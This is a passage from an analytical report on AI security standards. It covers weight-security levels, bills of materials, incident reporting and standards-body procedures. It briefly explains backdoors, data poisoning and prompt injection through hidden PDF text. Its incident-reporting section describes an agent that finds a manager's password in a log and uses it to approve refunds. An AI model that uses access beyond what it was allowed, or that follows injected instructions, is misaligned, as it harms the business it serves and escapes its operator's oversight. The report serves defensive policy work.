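If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, the retailer could search the list in minutes instead of writing to every supplier. The last item matters because a back door in a base model can survive after someone adapts and renames the model.

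SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for models and datasets, but suppliers have not agreed on which fields they must fill in, how detailed the entries should be or when to update them. One supplier could write "public web data" and another could list every website, and both files would be valid. A process standard could set a minimum, and a foundational standard could define what counts as a separate dataset or a new version of a model.

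Checking the contents is harder. A matching hash shows that the retailer has the file its supplier published, but not that the supplier described the training data honestly. The retailer cannot hash a model it reaches through an API, because it never receives the file, and the provider might replace the model without changing its name. A bill of materials for a hosted model therefore needs the provider to promise, preferably in the contract, to announce changes. A bill of materials also does not reveal poisoned data in a dataset that everyone still trusts.

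Other groups are working on some of these gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI has mapped risks and controls across the AI supply chain, and NIST plans an overlay of controls for AI developers. Plexal and GCSCC advised building on existing cybersecurity and supply-chain frameworks, which would spare smaller suppliers from answering two sets of questions.

### Security levels for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, and its owner cannot cut off the thief's access by changing a password. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto public platforms in 2023. The most capable models now represent billions of dollars of research and development, so both criminals and spies have reason to want them. Gekker and colleagues reported that the experts they consulted consistently described states actively targeting American AI.

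ETSI's "proportionate" protection and the risk assessments of ISO/IEC 27001 can suit both a retailer's small model and a leading laboratory's most valuable one, but neither gives an outsider a way to compare how well the two models are protected.

Security levels are an attempt at such a scale. Each level corresponds to the attackers a company should probably be able to stop. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set the levels out in a 2024 RAND report, and Nevo and Lahav later worked on the agenda by Gekker and colleagues.

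| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Approximate maximum budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL-2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | $10,000 |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL-4 | Leading state-level cyber organisations in their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL-5 | The most capable of those organisations, giving the theft top priority | $1 billion |

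The steps between security levels are very uneven. An attacker at SL-5 has a hundred times the budget of one at SL-4 and can spend years on an attack. The levels mainly concern theft, so they are of little use to a company that releases its weights openly, though it must still prevent tampering with the files. They also give little protection against distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing its weights.

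The RAND report suggested security measures for each level, but those are one research organisation's recommendations. Gekker and colleagues wanted standards to specify the technical controls, access policies and monitoring that each level requires, when each level applies and how a company can verify that it meets the requirements. They proposed parallel standards for valuable research knowledge, such as training methods and evaluation results. A competitor who learned how a laboratory trained its model might not need the weights.

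No international standard yet specifies which controls satisfy each security level (SL). Writing one is difficult because the levels describe results, while auditors can mostly inspect only precautions. Penetration testers can imitate an SL-2 attacker for a few thousand dollars, but nobody will spend the billion dollars needed to test whether a data centre meets SL-5. A lack of known thefts is also weak evidence of security, since a skilled spy would try to leave no trace.

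The people with the best evidence may also be unable to share it. Gekker and colleagues noted that public reports cover only a fraction of real attacks, especially those on the most valuable targets, and that government agencies see techniques that most researchers do not. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to describe these techniques to an international committee whose members may include countries they suspect of using them. A laboratory would not want to publish a precise account of its defences either.

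A committee could still start with the lower levels and with controls it can measure. Gekker and colleagues favoured requirements for encryption, access and network separation over a general duty to "adequately protect" weights. An assessor could also directly test a limit on the rate of outgoing data. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company far more time to notice. Compression would shorten the theft, however, and an insider might carry the weights out on a disk, so other controls would be needed too.

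### Protecting weights and data during training

Security is harder during training because thousands of chips constantly read data and update the weights, and researchers dislike anything that slows them down. Gekker and colleagues proposed separate security specifications for this phase, covering attestation, in which a machine uses cryptography to prove which software it is running, and a permission system that controls access to weights and data. The aim is to prove the integrity of the whole training process with negligible loss of speed.

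The specifications would include limits on delay, which could differ between stages of the data flow. If each training step takes ten seconds, a security check that adds 50 milliseconds to each step would lengthen training by 0.5%, or about 11 hours in a 90-day run. A laboratory might accept this delay for access to the weights but not for every file its researchers open. If the machines run the check during the next step, the added delay could be close to zero. A committee would need measurements from several large training runs to choose sensible limits, and few organisations outside the leading laboratories can supply them.

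Such proof could show that a laboratory trained its model only on approved files and that nobody changed them between approval and training, but the checks would still pass if someone had poisoned a file before the laboratory approved it. The proposal needs performance standards for delay, measurement standards for integrity and process standards for deciding who may approve data. It should also involve both security specialists and the engineers who run the training, since a control that seems to add little overhead may slow training in practice.

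### Reporting flaws and incidents

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software normally reports the affected version and the steps that trigger the flaw. The vendor repeats the steps, traces the cause to its code and releases a patch. The flaw gets an identifier, usually a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Users can check whether they have installed the patch.

AI systems don't fit the usual process for reporting and fixing software flaws. A prompt that produces a forbidden answer once may not do so again, so a vendor might test it once, see nothing wrong and close the report. The flaw comes from the model's training, so there may be no line of code to repair, and retraining may make an attack work less often without stopping it. The same attack may also work on models from several companies, which makes it unclear whether they share one flaw or have separate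 ones. A flaw's severity also depends on what each system is allowed to do. Gekker and colleagues criticised existing scoring systems, such as the widely used CVSS, for focusing on how easily attackers can exploit a system and paying little attention to wider effects on society.

Some incidents involve no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. If hidden text in a PDF makes a company's refund assistant pay a thief, the agencies count the payment as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. If the assistant is told to clear a backlog of complaints, finds a manager's password in a log and uses it to approve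 refunds, that is a control incident. It would have been a near-miss if the company had blocked the login just in time.

The distinction makes sense for prevention, because the two cases call for different defences. It works less well on a reporting form, because at first the retailer knows only that money is missing, and it may take weeks to find out whether anyone planted an instruction. A shared format should let the retailer report the cause as unknown and correct it later, instead of making it choose between two agencies or two forms.

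Existing guidance covers attacks on AI systems better than it covers misuse and malfunction. EN 304 223 requires organisations to publish a vulnerability policy and prepare an incident plan. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, covers cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) explained at a NIST workshop in May in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Attacks on AI systems fit that guide fairly well. NIST's *AI Incident Management* therefore proposed two lines of work, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Splitting the work should produce the update sooner, although a retailer that finds money missing may need both documents.

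NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, covers a workshop that drew more than 400 participants. It lists future work on SP 800-61, evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. An earlier NIST report (2026) on monitoring AI systems after release recorded repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring.

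*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), from the same workshop, includes common data fields, naming and standards for incident management in a list of topics for NIST. Without common fields, reports from different companies can't be combined.

| Field | Why a report needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version, provider and safeguards | The same model can behave differently from one provider to another |
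| Tools and permissions | They determine how much damage the system could do |
| Number of attempts and successes | The flaw may appear only some of the time |
| Cause, including "unknown" | Investigators may need weeks to find it |
| Actual harm and likely harm | Near-misses can reveal weaknesses before anyone loses money |
| Other products that use the model | Their operators need a warning |
| Success rate after the fix | New training may reduce the problem without removing it |

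The interface standard described in the table would also need foundational standards, above all for naming flaws and rating their severity. NIST, NSA and CISA advised organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents, but listed severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, companies may rate similar flaws differently, and a government that receives their reports cannot tell which to read first.

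A process standard would then have to specify who tells whom, and how soon. The agencies' practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and these aims can conflict. Other companies need a prompt that reliably defeats a popular model so they can test their own systems, but criminals would want it too. Researchers often give software vendors time to release a patch before publishing the details, but a deadline of, say, 90 days makes less sense when the developer cannot promise a complete fix. The format could have a public part that describes the weakness and a restricted part with the working prompt, which only affected developers and trusted responders would receive.

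Companies also have a motive to stay silent, since a report can damage their reputation or help someone sue them. If reporting is voluntary, the most open company may appear to have the worst record. Even complete reports would give only the number of incidents. Comparing systems also requires knowing how much each one is used, because ten wrongful refunds in 1,000 requests are a much bigger problem than ten in a million. Companies may be less willing to share usage figures than incidents.

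## How a proposal becomes a standard and who decides

A shared format for AI incident reports would help the retailer, its model provider and the agencies that receive the reports, but the retailer cannot submit one to ISO/IEC for a vote on its own. It needs a sponsor with the right to propose work, and several countries have to provide experts to write the text. Conditions like these partly determine which gaps standards bodies fill.

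### Getting a proposal accepted at ISO/IEC

Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, a proposal within an existing committee's subject can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, or the management of ISO or IEC. It can also come from an outside organisation with "category A liaison" status, which is open only to non-profits with members worldwide or across a broad region. These organisations can comment on drafts but not vote. The retailer's realistic options are therefore to persuade its national body or an international trade association to make the proposal.

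The sponsor uses the proposal form to justify the project, relate it to the committee's business plan, suggest a working group and say when the standard should be available. The sponsor also nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's chair and secretariat then have about two weeks to check the proposal and compare it with existing work.

Countries join a committee either as participating members, which have a duty to vote, or as observers. Only participating members vote on a proposal, normally over 12 weeks, and it has to meet two conditions:

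- At least two-thirds of the votes are in favour.
- At least five of the members voting in favour nominate experts to work on the project. In a committee with 16 or fewer participating members, four are enough.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against without a written reason. Suppose 12 members vote for the incident format, eight vote against and ten abstain. If all eight opponents give reasons, support is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the proposal fails. If three give no reason, support is 12 out of 17, or 71%, and it passes. The secretariat may not judge the quality of the reasons, so a vote against counts even if its reason is weak.

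Finding experts can be harder than winning the vote. National bodies nominate the experts, but employers usually pay for their time. If only four of the 12 supporters nominate someone, the proposal fails, although its sponsor can ask for another four weeks to find a fifth. A management board can also accept fewer than five when only a few countries have the necessary knowledge. Even so, subjects that matter to several large companies will rarely lack experts, but a standard that many countries want may never get started because too few employers will release staff.

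### From first draft to publication

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a subject that may not be ready | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | Members comment on one or more drafts | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
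| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. A committee can cut this to 20 weeks by shortening the first vote, leaving out the committee stage and, if the enquiry leads to no technical changes, skipping the approval stage. Most of the time outside these periods goes on writing and dealing with comments, since the committee has to respond to every one.

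A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months. If the project misses the limit, ISO/IEC cancel it automatically. If the committee cannot settle every technical question in time, it can publish a technical specification instead. ISO/IEC 27090 took four years to write, so projects on AI security may well need the extension.

The time limit is more flexible for test methods, because ISO/IEC can pause a project and its deadline while several laboratories check whether a draft test gives them similar results. A committee working on a test for prompt injection could use the pause to run such a trial.

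At the committee stage, the chair decides whether members have reached consensus. The chair has to hear sustained opposition from an important interest and try to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto. The enquiry stage that follows is stricter. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If participating members vote 21 to 9 for a draft and other countries vote 15 to 5 for it, the draft meets the first requirement with 70% but fails the second, because 14 of the 50 votes, or 28%, are negative.

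### Starting work at ETSI and ITU-T

At ETSI, four member organisations can propose a new work item, and the relevant technical committee decides whether to adopt it. All four could be companies, so they do not need a national standards body's support first. The committee can also approve a technical specification itself. A European standard takes longer because ETSI has to consult the national standards bodies, which then vote on it.

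At ITU-T, a government or a company sends a written contribution to a study group, which decides at a meeting whether to take up the work. Most purely technical texts then go through a fast procedure with a four-week last call for comments. Texts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure, in which member states make the final decision.

A company that wants a standard quickly will often find ETSI the easiest of the three. However, support from four members is weaker evidence of worldwide demand than a two-thirds vote of countries, and other regions may be slower to accept the resulting standard.

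### How EN 304 223 came about

The British government had done much of the work on EN 304 223 before ETSI started. The text is based on the November 2023 guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used them to draft a code of 12 principles and asked for views on it in 2024.

According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025), 123 people and organisations responded. Of the 116 who answered the question about the government's approach, 80% (about 93) agreed, 13 disagreed and 10 did not know. This single question covered the voluntary code, the plan for a global standard and the choice of ETSI, so someone who liked the code but preferred ISO/IEC could say so only in a comment. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted compulsory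 requirements immediately.

After the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life, and recognised people affected by AI as a separate group. It replaced the term "data controller" with "data custodian" because the old term already has a meaning in data protection law. A minority of respondents had asked for more detail, so DSIT also commissioned Kainos, an IT company, to write an implementation guide.

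DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI published the technical specification in April 2025, three months after the code. ISO/IEC allow about the same time for the first vote on a proposal. Hall described how DSIT and the British Standards Institution then helped gather comments on the draft European standard, including at an online session on 6 November. The national vote ended in December, and ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, a little over two years after the guidelines.

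The government sponsor saved ETSI's members a lot of time by providing a complete text, a guide, evidence of support, and officials whose job was to keep the project moving. But DSIT, a UK ministry, had made the main choices before most of Europe was involved, and national bodies across the EU then had to adopt the resulting text. Of the 72 organisations that told DSIT where they were based, 54% were in the UK and only 7%, or about five, were elsewhere in Europe. These figures probably understate how international the views were, because some of the trade associations that responded had members in other countries.

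### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to save time in a similar way with its "zero drafts". In a pilot project that began in 2025, it collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, including people who cannot spend three years on a committee. It then writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems.

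A zero draft mainly shortens the preparatory stage, when a working group might otherwise spend months agreeing on an outline. It does not remove any votes, and a committee may rewrite or reject the text. For the incident format, a zero draft could avoid a lot of argument about which fields to include, but countries would still have to nominate experts and vote.

Whoever writes the first full draft also has an advantage, because committee members can amend a paragraph more easily than they can replace a document's whole approach. NIST can reduce this problem by publishing early outlines and explaining which comments it rejected. Other countries may still see a polished American draft as an attempt to settle the matter in advance, as they might have seen the British code.

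### The European Commission's request

EU product laws have relied on harmonised standards since 1985, and the Commission can ask for a standard directly. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and it issued a revised request in June 2025. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, develops these standards.

The request covers the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as some AI in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their security measures must address, where appropriate, data poisoning, poisoned components, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

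The Commission did not send this request to ETSI. EN 304 223 covers many of the same attacks, but a company that follows it is not thereby presumed to comply with the AI Act.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. It said they explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or write the standards. The Commission has more power at the end, when it decides whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal.

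It judges drafts by a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 304 223 would be hard to reconcile with all three criteria, since it requires "proportionate" protection, contains no agreed tests and requires staff training. Security tests that meet the checklist are also hard to design, because two laboratories can attack the same chatbot in very different ways.

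In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail in the standards, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management, because its concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard on a subject that already had an international one.

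### Delays and emergency measures

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August. Their technical board responded with several emergency measures that autumn. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the board postponed all new AI proposals with no direct link to the Commission's request until after the public enquiry on the requested standards. The board accepted that some of these proposals met a market need. A proposal on permissions for AI agents, for example, could have had to wait despite plenty of support.

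The board also asked for small drafting groups of already active experts, and it allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if the enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes skipping the vote as exceptional and temporary. Under this rule, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The enquiry remains open to everyone, but a hospital that found a serious flaw in the draft might have to wait until that version for a fix.

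Delays like this are common in European standardisation. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith compared the AI Act with the EU's rules on radio equipment. Those rules had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than ten years, even though cement is a well-understood product. This suggests that AI's novelty explains only part of the delay.

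### Where the cybersecurity standard stands

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, is the draft that matters most for Article 15. It has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack listed in the Act, and requirements for testing, including red teaming. It does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so a company will need other standards for its servers and networks.

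The draft is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is good enough, but its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds suited to every kind of high-risk system. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may also use alternative measures if it justifies those alternatives in its technical documentation. That flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it leaves providers to make some of the decisions that buyers hoped would be settled by a standard.

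The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026). As of December 2026, the draft does not yet appear to be a finished standard.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original deadline for the AI Act standards |
| August 2025 | Extended deadline |
| 7 May 2026 | Cybersecurity draft goes to enquiry |
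| 14 October 2026 | First harmonised standard for the Act takes effect, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Listed publication date for the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start to apply to high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last two dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The dates were previously August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment's text mentions the delayed preparation of standards, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that this delay was one reason for the postponement.

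Companies may not be able to rely on the cybersecurity standard soon after it is published, because the Commission has to assess and cite it first. For the quality management standard, EN 18286, this took about three months. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in about April 2027, nearly eight months before the first high-risk rules apply. A company that needs longer than that to redesign and test its product would have to start from the draft and risk wasting some of the work.

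There is no such timetable for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code brings no presumption of compliance.

### Who can afford to take part

The main cost of helping to write a standard is working time. If an expert spends one day a week on a project for 46 weeks a year, and each day costs the employer 500 euros, the total is 23,000 euros a year, or 69,000 euros over three years. A large AI company can send several such experts and keep them on the project until the last vote, while the retailer would struggle to justify sending one.

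Many countries are absent as well. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology, which has more than 500 standards in development. ISO has over 160 members. The other countries can still vote on finished drafts, but by then the scope and most of the wording are hard to change.

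The EU helps fund the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions. The Commission reports average annual grants ranging from 366,000 euros for ETUC to 1.65 million euros for Small Business Standards. The grants cover all their standards work, including AI. Five part-time AI experts at 23,000 euros each would use almost a third of ETUC's grant.

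The funding seems to help. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. But the four organisations still cite the length of projects, the cost and a shortage of skills as obstacles. The small drafting groups of 2025 may have made this worse, since the experts who were already active tended to be those whose employers could spare them.

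It is hard to establish who has the most influence in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standardisation. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

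Neither side has strong evidence. JTC 21's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission has no official figures of its own. "Independents" could include consultants who do not have to disclose their industry clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because someone who rewrites the draft every week will shape it more than someone who attends two meetings a year.

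In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung and her colleagues similarly argued that weak public scrutiny lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit their commercial interests. To check whether companies have done so, someone would have to compare successive drafts and find out who proposed each change. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted in April that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes.

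The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would be an easy first step and would not expose any company's technical secrets.

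### The case for industry expertise

The Commission considers a central role for industry reasonable because turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge and because companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This argument is fairly strong in AI security. Few people outside the leading laboratories know how much a security check slows down a large training run, and an engineer who has run a chatbot for a million customers will know which alarms staff ignore. A committee without such people could easily write a requirement that looks strict but can't be carried out.

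Companies also have different interests. A model developer may prefer loose requirements, while a bank that buys the model wants firm ones and a testing company profits from frequent tests. A committee that includes all three will probably produce a better standard than one made up only of developers. But technical expertise does not entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear.

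### When providers write their own rules

Without official standards, companies have to decide what "robust" or "secure" means for their products. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that AI providers are therefore setting the standards that others will later use to judge them. A provider interprets a general legal requirement, chooses a test and records the result. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators look at that record because they have little else to compare the system with. The provider's interpretation gradually becomes the accepted meaning of the law.

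The article proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The duty of "proportionate" protection in EN 304 223 would fail this test because the provider decides what is proportionate.

The article cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard set an acceptable number of false accusations or defined adequate human review. The case shows how much harm can build up without an outside standard, although one might not have prevented it, since authorities can ignore standards. The case also concerns errors and discrimination rather than attacks.

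The prediction about courts remains largely untested for AI security. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so European providers have not yet had to defend their own definitions of security under them. A court could reject a provider's definition, so writing one is a risk as well as an advantage. But the longer the official standard takes, the more products companies will have designed around their own tests, and the more they will have to lose if JTC 21 chooses a stricter test.

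## How experts and governments rank what to standardise first

Few people can write a test for prompt injection or a format for incident reports, and they cannot spend the same day on both, so the order of projects matters. One group of researchers had a panel score projects by importance and cost. NIST sorted topics by urgency and scientific readiness, and the ITU gathered opinions at workshops. The European Union and China mostly start with the standards needed to support their own rules.

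### How Gekker and colleagues scored projects

Gekker and colleagues produced the most detailed ranking, in four steps:

1. Researchers from Irregular and RAND invited 30 senior experts to an interview and spoke to five of them for about an hour each. From their notes they drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. At a workshop, 14 other experts proposed more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 68. The experts rated the importance of each from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their reasons in small groups. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
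3. Seven further experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way on each project, leaving out student work and papers that nobody had put into practice.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted them to a much steeper scale, based on how the scoring guide had described each rating.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
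|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The average number of points is a project's importance score. The second score is:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The last bracket lowers the score of crowded subjects. If four groups already work on a problem, a new group gets credit for one-fifth of the value, because the researchers did not know which group would contribute most.

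Equal sharing suits research better than standards. Another team studying how to protect model weights might find something the others missed, but another format for incident reports would make reports harder to combine. Joining an existing project can also be worth far more than an equal share, as when an ISO/IEC proposal has four of the five experts it needs and will fail without one more.

"Establish AI security standards" has an importance score of 32.50 and a cost-effectiveness score of 0.54, so the denominator in the formula must be about 60. An effort score of 6 with nine existing efforts would give 60, and so would an effort score of 15 with three. The published tables leave out both inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the experts thought standards were hard to write or the researchers found many people already writing them. The denominator is about 14 for red-teaming specifications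 and more than 1,300 for permission frameworks for AI agents.

### Where standards came in the ranking

The table shows the projects closest to standards work, with the leader of each list for comparison.

| Project | Importance score | Place for importance | Cost-effectiveness score | Place for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 | Not in top ten |
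| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 3 | 0.03 | Not in top ten |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 7 | 1.74 | Left out |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 10 | 0.84 | 4 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | Not in top ten | 0.54 | 7 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 | Not in top ten | 1.27 | 2 |
| Standard taxonomy | 15.20 | Not in top ten | 0.51 | 9 |
| AI security resource hub | 8.75 | Not in top ten | 2.29 | 1 |

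The published cost-effectiveness list omits assessment and auditing protocols, although they have the second-highest score. If they were included, red-teaming specifications would come third, standards eighth and the taxonomy tenth. The omission is odd because the risk management framework for agents appears in both lists.

The experts evidently thought standards were useful and fairly practical, while the projects they rated most important tended to need government action or years of research. Standards scored almost four times as high for importance as a resource hub, a curated collection of tools and guidance. A small team with a few months could reasonably start with the hub, but a government with a large budget would do better to look at the importance list.

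The ranking is also little help in deciding which standard to write first, because "AI security standards" is a single entry, in seventh place. Several other entries would also be standards if a recognised body adopted them. A taxonomy is a foundational standard, red-teaming specifications would be mostly measurement standards, and a risk management framework is a process standard. A standards body that looked only at the seventh entry would underestimate how much of its work the panel wanted.

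The effort estimates may be too low for formal standards. All seven people who made them had experience in AI and cybersecurity, but Gekker and colleagues did not report whether any had taken a text through a standards committee. A good red-teaming specification might take six months to write, but getting two-thirds of voting countries to accept it could take three years.

### How much depends on a few ratings

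The individual ratings are not public, but for some projects only one set of whole-number ratings from 14 people or fewer fits the published average and spread of points.

| Project | Ratings that fit | Importance score | Average on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | Four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | Five 5s, five 4s, two 3s | 46.00 | 4.25 |
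| AI security standards | Four 5s, five 4s, five 3s | 32.50 | 3.93 |
| Standard taxonomy | One 5, five 4s, two 3s, two 2s | 15.20 | 3.50 |

On the original scale, standards scored almost the same as the deterrence strategy, which came first for importance. Each received four 5s. But experts could skip projects, and it appears that only nine rated the deterrence strategy while all 14 rated standards, so the deterrence strategy's four 5s had more effect on its score. If the other five experts had each given it a 3, its score would have been 30.50, lower than the score for standards.

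A single vote could also have changed the ranking of standards substantially. If one expert had rated them 5 instead of 4, their importance score would have been 38.93, the sixth highest. If one had rated them 4 instead of 5, their cost-effectiveness score would have fallen to about 0.43, and they would have dropped from eighth to 11th or lower among all the projects.

A steep scale is defensible in principle because the best project may be worth many times an average one, but with so few raters, it makes the order depend mainly on who gave a 5. Gekker and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates were sensitive to individual judgements and that the conversion might amplify extreme ratings. The gap between standards and a taxonomy looks fairly reliable on either scale, but small differences in rank should carry almost no weight.

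### Whose priorities they are

The researchers recruited experts through professional networks. They described the group as global, but the participant tables list sectors and fields, and identify a country only for one interviewee in the US government and one in the British government. The results clearly have an American focus, as the project ranked most important is a US government strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Gekker and colleagues also concentrated on the most capable models, so the needs of an online retailer with a refund assistant were unlikely to rank near the top.

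Irregular, which employs three of the authors and helped design the study, could profit from the ranking. Two of the three co-founded the company and own part of it. The disclosure statement lists recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols and more security standards. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents.

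RAND used disclosure and independent review to address possible bias. Its reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure statement before they started. They had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

That is a serious safeguard, and outside experts provided the importance and effort ratings. It is also hard to see leaving out auditing protocols, which would have ranked second, as an attempt to promote Irregular. But reviewers can check a formula more easily than they can notice a project that nobody proposed. A second panel, chosen by people with no commercial interest and with more members from outside the United States, would be a better check than further review of the first.

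### NIST's three tiers

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), also known as AI 100-5, has no scores. NIST judged each topic on four questions:

- Do experts and other interested parties agree that an international standard is needed?
- Would worldwide participation make the standard better, faster to write or more widely used?
- Would having it soon make a large difference, for example because other standards depend on it?
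- Is there enough science to build on?

It then sorted the topics into three tiers. The table shows those that bear on security.

| Tier | Topics related to security | What is holding some of them back |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, test methods and metrics, protection against attacks specific to AI, information about data and components, training data practices, incident response plans | Red-teaming protocols, ways to measure how well safeguards work, and ways for users to report vulnerabilities to developers need more research |
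| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Conformity assessment, datasets for testing | Both depend on standards that have to come first |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Ways to explain a system's output, design of decisions that people and AI make together | The basic research is unfinished |

Security and privacy are in the top tier because attacks such as data poisoning create needs that ordinary cybersecurity does not meet, and because researchers have already described many of the attacks and defences. Conformity assessment comes lower because nobody can check a product against a requirement that does not exist yet. NIST advised committees to write standards that assessors could later check. EN 304 223 would have benefited from that advice, since it calls for "proportionate" protection, which is hard to check.

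The plan is more useful for deciding which topics should wait than which should come first. NIST assigned the tiers by judgement and put eight of the 13 topics in the top one, without ranking those eight. A committee with only five experts would still have to choose between terminology and incident response, because both are in the top tier.

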